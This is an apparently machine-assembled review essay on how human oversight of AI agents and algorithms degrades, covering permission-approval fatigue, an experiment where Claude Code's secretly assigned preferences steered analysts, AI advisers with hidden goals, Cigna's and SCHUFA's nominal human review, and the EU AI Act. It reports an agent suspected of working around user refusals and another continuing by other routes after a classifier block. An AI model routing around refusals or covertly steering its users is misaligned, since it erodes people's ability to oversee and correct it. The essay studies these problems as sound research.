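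To separate the two explanations, researchers have to follow the same people over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this with 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines in their latest tenth of reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

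Individuals therefore do change, at least when reviewing finished code. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points more to habit than to justified trust. But better code would also attract fewer comments. The agents all received updates during the period, and the researchers did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise. It points to the smooth growth of the longest turns and also notes that its own staff intervened less as Claude improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

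Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, 99.9% of turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a human would need, not the time the model runs, and it comes from tests where mistakes had no real consequences. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

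Even if models can do more alone, users may have good reason to hold them back. A model that can complete a long task may still fail at it half the time, and how much harm a failure does depends on what the model can access. The overhang compares what models can do with how much autonomy they exercise, so it doesn't establish that users underestimate their agents.

How much autonomy users grant also depends on the default. Permission prompts were on by default for new users when Anthropic did the study, but they have been off by default for new users since August 2026. A rise in unattended work after that date would therefore be poor evidence that people had come to trust Claude more.

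### Whether approval shows trust or fatigue

*Let the Agent Do It?* is the most direct study of what people mean when they approve a request. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and about a fifth said they approved by default.

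Some of the survey answers suggest that people approve requests out of trust. Of the respondents, 57% said they were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker. Respondents also said they treated requests differently, with 76.6% looking more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. Someone who approves routine requests quickly but stops at a deletion is using trust sensibly.

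Other answers suggest fatigue or pressure. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee who tried to read each request called it "exhausting". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and another interviewee described approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

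*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that designers should not treat it as a stable preference. A system that learns from a user's past approvals which actions to allow in future could give standing permission to actions the user approved only because they were tired.

Self-reports probably make people look more careful than they are. In the same survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, while the testers in Anthropic's trial let through 86% of dangerous commands. The two groups differed, and practitioners who volunteer for a study of permissions may care about them more than most. But people who approve by reflex may also not notice they are doing it.

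A better test would repeat Anthropic's swap the next morning. If testers missed dangerous commands because they were tired, they should catch more of them after a night's sleep. If they missed them because they had come to trust Claude over 50 harmless prompts, sleep should make less difference.

Refusals can mislead users too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee suspected that Codex had found a way around the refusals, and couldn't tell whether its new approach respected them. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the task likewise continues and Claude looks for another route. A user who thinks that refusing one command rules out a whole approach underestimates what the agent may still do.

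### Replacing the reviewer or supporting one

Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that a classifier doesn't tire and that few users were reviewing commands carefully anyway. Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks entirely to avoid the prompts. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although more productive teams may have adopted it sooner.

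Anthropic had earlier conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. The trial doesn't contradict this, because it compared the classifier with typical reviewers, not careful ones. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A careful person has one advantage over the classifier, because they know what they meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history. The trial didn't test this advantage, because the swapped commands were dangerous whatever the tester had asked for.

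Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi blame the design of agents for the failure of human review, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge each request while pursuing their own goals and following output that arrives faster than they can read it. They also lose practice at the work they are checking, as Bainbridge warned that operators in industrial plants would.

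They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the models may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

Their remedies include breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to productivity targets that penalize careful review. They would also redesign approvals so that users judge fewer, larger pieces of work. They further propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did in its trial. An employer could use the results to decide when someone needs a break, but could also use them to rate staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a form of workplace surveillance.

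Much of their evidence comes from people using chatbots or older kinds of automation, and they don't test their set of remedies on people overseeing agents. They expect some resistance because early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan.

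Both sides agree that nobody can properly review hundreds of commands a day. Mitchell and colleagues also support automated checks that leave people free for decisions requiring judgement. The two sides disagree about how this automation affects the person afterwards. Auto mode returns control to the user after repeated blocks, when the agent is having trouble and the decisions are likely to be hardest. By then, the user may not have looked at a command for hours.

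Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how asking a person more often could make an agent less safe. A guard gives each of 125 actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but tires after *C* reviews. After *n* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

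With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it levels off at 20%, after 65 reviews. If the guard sends every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends only the riskiest 64%, 42% get through, even though some dangerous actions skip review.

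Turan assumes the fatigue curve and presents the result as a reason to run a study on people. In this model, an extra review does harm only if a harmless action takes up attention the reviewer later needs for a dangerous one. Asking less often therefore helps only if the guard can already tell many harmless actions from dangerous ones. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't account for most of what they missed.

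Yan's experiment is a small test of whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In one version, a model approved eight harmless actions and left participants with ten to judge, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by participants who judged all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a full working day.

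## Analysts who adopted their agent's choices as their own

A reviewer can recognise a dangerous command as a mistake whatever the user intended. Many choices in a data analysis have no single right answer, so it is harder to notice when an agent has made them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

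Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* tested this assumption in a randomised experiment in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to analyse a dataset and recommend a policy. On four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options each analyst's agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and they chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%.

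### How a choice of measure can settle the answer

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. According to a detailed if sensational Chinese account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), about 40% of members had enrolled. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and otherwise drop it, but it had not defined productivity.

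Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. Suppose the service persuades farmers to use more fertiliser, which raises the harvest from 5 to 5.25 tonnes per hectare and operating costs from $1,000 to $1,030 per hectare. Yield per hectare rises by 5%, well above the threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only 1.9%, and on that measure the board should close the service.

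The agent can't calculate anything until someone picks a measure. An agent assigned to favour yield per hectare might argue that this measure is familiar and doesn't fluctuate with fuel prices. An agent assigned to the other side might argue that a bigger harvest doesn't help a farmer who spends more growing it than it is worth. Both arguments are reasonable. The analyst agrees with whichever one the agent makes, so the coin flip that assigned the agent's side also determines the measure. The agent then writes the code, and the estimate falls above or below the threshold.

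The other decisions worked the same way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list of options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who followed their agent on each decision:

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
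| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or a direct comparison adjusted for differences between them | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, and together they allowed 16 different analyses of the same data.

The agent had hidden instructions to treat its assigned option as its own view, raise it at the relevant point and make the strongest case the data supported. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

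### How often the coin flip decided

Herdağdelen and colleagues found that analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often, on average, when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

If nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the 86% figure means that in 72% of decisions the analyst would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. In the remaining 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the coin would have matched it about half the time, which adds the other 14%.

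The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it. The estimated effect of 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also had an estimated 23-point effect on whether analysts recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this wasn't significant either (p = 0.110). With only one recommendation from each of 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

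The effect at this stage may also be weak because the earlier choices had already largely determined the recommendation. Once an analyst has an estimate, it is either above or below the board's threshold, which leaves little room for disagreement. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

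Analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own in only 38 cases. In those cases, they switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, an estimated effect of 53 percentage points (p < 0.001). One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued for changes to two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

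### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained in a survey why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who departed from it at least once (71 and 73 on a scale of 0 to 100).

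These answers fit the idea that many analysts underestimated how much the agent had decided, but each can also be explained another way. The survey asked for reasons, not for where the reasons came from, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally give it as their reason without saying who made it. The 15% figure is therefore weak evidence of whom the analysts would have credited if asked directly.

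The ownership question was about the recommendation, where the agent had the least direct influence. An analyst could correctly think "I compared the estimate with the threshold and drew the conclusion myself" and still overlook how the estimate was produced. Analysts also recalled most of their decisions accurately. Fowler learned about his eggs from his phone after the purchase, whereas these analysts were present for every choice and could have refused any of them.

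A more direct test would ask each analyst how likely they would have been to choose differently if the agent had argued the opposite. For the analytical decisions, the correct answer is about 72% on average. Analysts who said 20% would be underestimating the agent's influence, while those who said 70% would understand its influence and not mind it.

People misreport what influences their judgment even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed undergraduates', even though the estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgment. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied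 on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

### Persuasion and deference

Being persuaded by a good argument is not a failure of oversight. In the classic experiments on automation bias, the computer was wrong and the gauges showed it, whereas here neither option was wrong and the agent argued honestly.

The analysts also had reason to think their agent gave competent advice on methods. Besides the 50 who used it, 11 recruits chose to work without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used AI found serious errors in 6 of those 11 analyses but in only 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The 11 chose their own group, so they may have differed from the rest in skill, but the gap is large.

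KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Those cases look more like deference than persuasion, although an analyst could have weighed the options silently. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to separate the two. They write that, "whether they were persuaded or went along", participants let the agent's assigned preferences settle most of the analysis.

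The harm falls mainly on whoever relies on the report. A board that hires an analyst to define productivity expects the definition to reflect the analyst's experience. In this trial, it mostly reflected a lean assigned to the agent by coin flip. Outside the trial, it would reflect the model's default preferences, which are quite uniform. An agent with no assigned lean picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

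If many teams use the same model, their studies may agree because the model tends to choose certain methods, and readers could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warned of such a "false consensus", including in reviews of AI safety. Regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026 among the quantitative social scientists surveyed for Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026).

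The trial also complicates Anthropic's description of coding work, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Whether to weight farms by their production can determine whether the board closes the service, the question the analyst was hired to answer, even though it seems like a choice about how to do the analysis.

### The sample and the task

All the analysts knew Python or R and had passed a causal inference test, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But nearly a third had two years or less of analysis experience, and they were new to agriculture. An agricultural economist might have arrived with a firm view on how to measure productivity and been less easily swayed by the agent.

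Research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but the sample of 50 was too small to rule out an effect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) found that expertise did matter when 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an agent. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and check the agent's output. The two results are compatible because checking helps an expert find invalid work, but both options in the cooperative's data were valid, so there was no error to find.

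The trial used one task with synthetic data, and no real farmer stood to lose anything. People may give in more easily when nothing depends on the answer. The researchers also told the agent to argue for one side. An ordinary agent also favors some choices, as the 91% figure suggests, but may not argue for them as hard.

KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The late registration hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which rests on random assignment and is far too large to have come from a favourable choice of analysis. It would matter more for a borderline result, such as the effect on recommendations.

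The trial had no comparison group in which analysts worked with a human colleague whose opinion was decided by a coin flip. An articulate colleague who had already written the code might have persuaded just as many analysts. The trial therefore shows that the agent influenced analysts, but not that it influenced them more than a person would have. However, a human colleague might have been named in the report, and readers could then have asked that person why they preferred yield per hectare.

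### Why an approval prompt would miss this

In this task, a permission prompt would request approval to run a script that divides each farm's harvest by its area. The script is harmless and the arithmetic is correct, so a careful reviewer should approve it and Claude Code's classifier should not block it. The analyst has usually agreed to the measure in conversation before the script exists.

Asking analysts to approve the decision itself would not help much, because they could already reject any option and sided with the agent 86% of the time. If the agent had asked "Use yield per hectare?", they would probably have agreed just as often, and the log would then have recorded the choice as a human decision.

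Reviewing the finished report has the same weakness, because a reviewer who looks for errors may find none. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs, yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. To see how much the agent's choices mattered, a reader would need to know which alternatives it rejected and how they would change the answer, which a single report doesn't normally show.

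Users' impressions of the agent are also a poor warning. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people in which some AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, such as a fitness tracker that locked the buyer into a subscription. These advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called one kind of misaligned adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of the other kind. Unlike the analysts, these people ended up preferring options that were worse for them.

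The paper on the Claude Code trial suggests that agents should present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first would leave a record of what the user thought, so any change of mind would be visible. Users might still abandon their original view, since analysts who had already taken a side did so in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

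## Credit scores, insurance claims and legally required human review

The analysts who followed Claude Code's advice still put their names on the recommendations. Banks and insurers also issue decisions in a person's name, and some laws require a person to make them. If that person almost always accepts a computer's output, applicants and patients may underestimate how much the computer decided, and the legally required review may be only a formality.

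### SCHUFA and the lender's decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan, and supplies them to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only provided information and that its partners made the decisions.

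OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which rejected her request in 2020. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA's scoring would fall outside the article if only the lender made a decision.

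In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. It found that the score met all three conditions in Article 22:

| Condition | Why SCHUFA's score met it |
|---|---|
| There is a decision | The term is broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay |
| It is based solely on automated processing | Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling |
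| It has legal or similarly significant effects | A low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases |

The finding about refusals came from the Wiesbaden court. The CJEU did not examine whether bank staff read the applications or who they thought was deciding. A high refusal rate doesn't show either, because a loan officer who considers each application carefully might still decide that a low score justifies refusal. The ruling therefore shows how much the score mattered to applicants, but contains no evidence that anyone at a bank misjudged the system.

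The CJEU also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, after the ruling, the duties under Article 22 fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

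Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German rule covered the use of scores but not their creation.

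The ruling applies only where the lender relies strongly on the score, so it might not cover a bank whose staff often depart from the score. A method from *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, could help show how strongly a bank relies on it. The method tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person, much as the Claude Code trial used coin flips to test whether analysts followed their agent. If changing only the score changes most of a bank's decisions, its staff are adding little judgment of their own.

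### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". PxDx checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff who can deny payment on medical grounds. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

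According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of them denied 121,000 claims. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

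Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was software for matching codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that news reports had misrepresented it. In a longer statement, Cigna says that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and applies after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. It also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match.

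The 94% figure refers to claims the software approved, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the others. Whether PxDx is an algorithm also matters little, because a simple list can settle a claim as completely as an advanced AI system can.

Cigna makes a better argument in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. It says its medical directors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on published research. On this view, the medical judgment went into writing the policy, and a doctor who opened the file would often find nothing that changed the decision. That is true only if the codes capture everything relevant, and in van Terheyden's case the full record led the outside reviewer to a different decision. One case can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A congressional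 letter to Cigna, reported by ProPublica, cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but that figure was for prior authorisations, which insurers decide before treatment.

### What the doctors knew

If their accounts are right, the former Cigna doctors seem to have known that the software in effect made the decision, and they signed anyway. One said "We literally click and submit", and another called the process "very frustrating". Patients were more likely to misjudge who was deciding, because they received a letter signed by a doctor. If they assume that a doctor has already considered their case, they could be less likely to appeal, which is the remaining check. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, though former employees attributed this to the hassle of appealing.

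The cost of individual review explains the doctors' behaviour better than a false belief does. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said reviewing each rejection individually would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months.

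Those five minutes could still be worthwhile for patients. Suppose 10% of the denials were wrong, a review caught 80% of the mistakes, and each mistake cost the patient $350. A review would then save patients an average of $28, while five minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $12.50. But the patient bears the loss and the insurer pays for the review. Similarly, in the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker checks too little because the institution bears most of the loss.

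Cigna denies having such an incentive. It says that savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors gain nothing by denying claims. But internal documents show that it weighed the savings in 2014, when it estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. It added the test. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

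Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, interviewed Debby Day, a doctor who did read the files and worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. She found cases that nurses had already screened but that still had the wrong name, body part or disease. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day says her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. Her account concerns a slower process than PxDx, but it suggests that a careful reviewer can catch errors and be penalised for the time it takes.

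### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had promised doctors would make the decisions but delivered "superficial rubber-stamping". In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let some plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the ruling to Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed. Cigna's description of its process is therefore central to the case, as SCHUFA's was.

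Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and says it wouldn't support the plaintiffs' claims even if accurate. By August 2026, the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), both sides asked to move the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action to 29 October 2026. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

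### Whether required review can work

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks laws rely too heavily on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveys 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its output, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

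His argument depends on whether people can correct an algorithm's mistakes. Besides the older research on automation bias, he draws on studies of risk scores in criminal courts. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants assessed defendants with or without a score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. Their departures from its advice therefore made the predictions worse on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead reports that the score did not improve accuracy at all. Both describe racial disparities in how the score affected decisions.

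People don't always defer to algorithms. In another experiment covered by *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Judges in one trial followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several studies found that officials often overrode algorithms. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool at first, then drifted back towards their old practice.

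Frequent overrides don't prove good oversight either, because reviewers can override for biased reasons and still miss the algorithm's worst errors. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a convict's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from a sentencing algorithm. Black convicts received longer sentences, which suggests that some departures may reflect the judges' own bias. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

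*Man and machine* describes research from 2025 in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges seem to have made good use of additional information, since including it in a model helped predict their decisions but not the weaker judges' decisions. Some reviewers can therefore improve on an algorithm, but a law that merely requires a human reviewer doesn't ensure that the reviewer will be one of them.

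Defenders of review reply that organisations usually set it up badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for slowing down the work. They also need to see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. According to the former employees, Cigna's PxDx reviewers had neither the time nor the patient records for a real review. Their case is therefore strong evidence against review without time or information, but little evidence about whether review works when reviewers have both.

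Authority to refuse isn't enough on its own. The testers in Anthropic's trial could reject any command but still approved most of the dangerous ones. Time may matter more. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

Both sides would reject a reviewer who approves decisions without examining them, but they disagree about what to do before anyone has shown that a particular form of review works. Green would hold back the algorithm until then. His position seems stronger where an organisation adopts a system mainly to save labour, because giving reviewers enough time would use up much of the saving.

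### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*) mainly concerns providers, the companies that supply these systems. Providers must deliver a system in a way that lets its overseers understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

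Article 14 also covers automation bias. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may follow the system's output automatically or trust it too much, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. The article doesn't require overseers to show that they resist the bias.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

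*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this division of duties, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A credit-scoring company could add a clear warning to its software to make loan officers aware of automation bias, but the bank controls their workload and could give them only ten seconds per application.

The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026, shortly before they were due to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

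| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as credit, employment and education | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an older scoring system without the oversight that Article 14 requires, although Article 22 of the data protection regulation already applies.

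The same amendment softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development.

### Whether awareness reduces the bias

There is little evidence that awareness helps. A reviewer can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which of its outputs are wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation research concluded that instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias. More recently, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and concluded that giving such people meaningful help was far from simple.

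*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study with a more encouraging result in its title, "Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias". Such a warning is close to what Article 14 calls for, but knowing that an AI makes errors is not quite the same as being aware of one's own tendency to defer to it. Someone can know that a scoring system is imperfect and still believe that they weigh each case on its merits. The estate agents who denied that a listed price had influenced them made that kind of mistake.

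Regulators will also have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists awareness of over-reliance as a requirement of effective oversight, and notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover such requirements. An inspector could ask loan officers whether they have heard of automation bias, but a yes would be weak evidence of awareness because most could quickly learn to give that answer.

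A better test would give only some officers the warning, then mix applications with known scoring errors into every officer's normal caseload. If the warned officers caught more of the errors, awareness would have helped. The test would also have to count how often officers overruled correct scores, because a warning that made them distrust every score would also lead them to catch more errors. It would have to run at the bank's usual pace, since a warning that helps when officers have ten minutes per application may not help when they have ten seconds.

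## What users believe about agents, and whether it changes how they check

Warning a loan officer about automation bias helps only if people's beliefs about a system change how they check it. Researchers have recorded users' beliefs about AI agents and run experiments that change people's beliefs about an AI, but they have rarely measured how closely the same people then check its work.

### What novices expected agents to do

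Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared how companies market agents with what happens when newcomers use them. They reviewed 102 products and found that companies advertised them for three broad uses: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides, and doing research or giving recommendations. They then watched 31 people try OpenAI's Operator and Manus, a general-purpose agent that displays a detailed log of its actions. Most of the participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each did two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a ten-minute talk, while thinking aloud.

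Some participants underestimated how much the agents would do or decide. One thought they had to supply source material for the slides, but the agent did the research itself. Others expected to lead the agent through a task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, which the agent treated as the whole job. A participant planning a holiday complained that the agent never asked about hotel rooms: "Do I want one bed or 2?"

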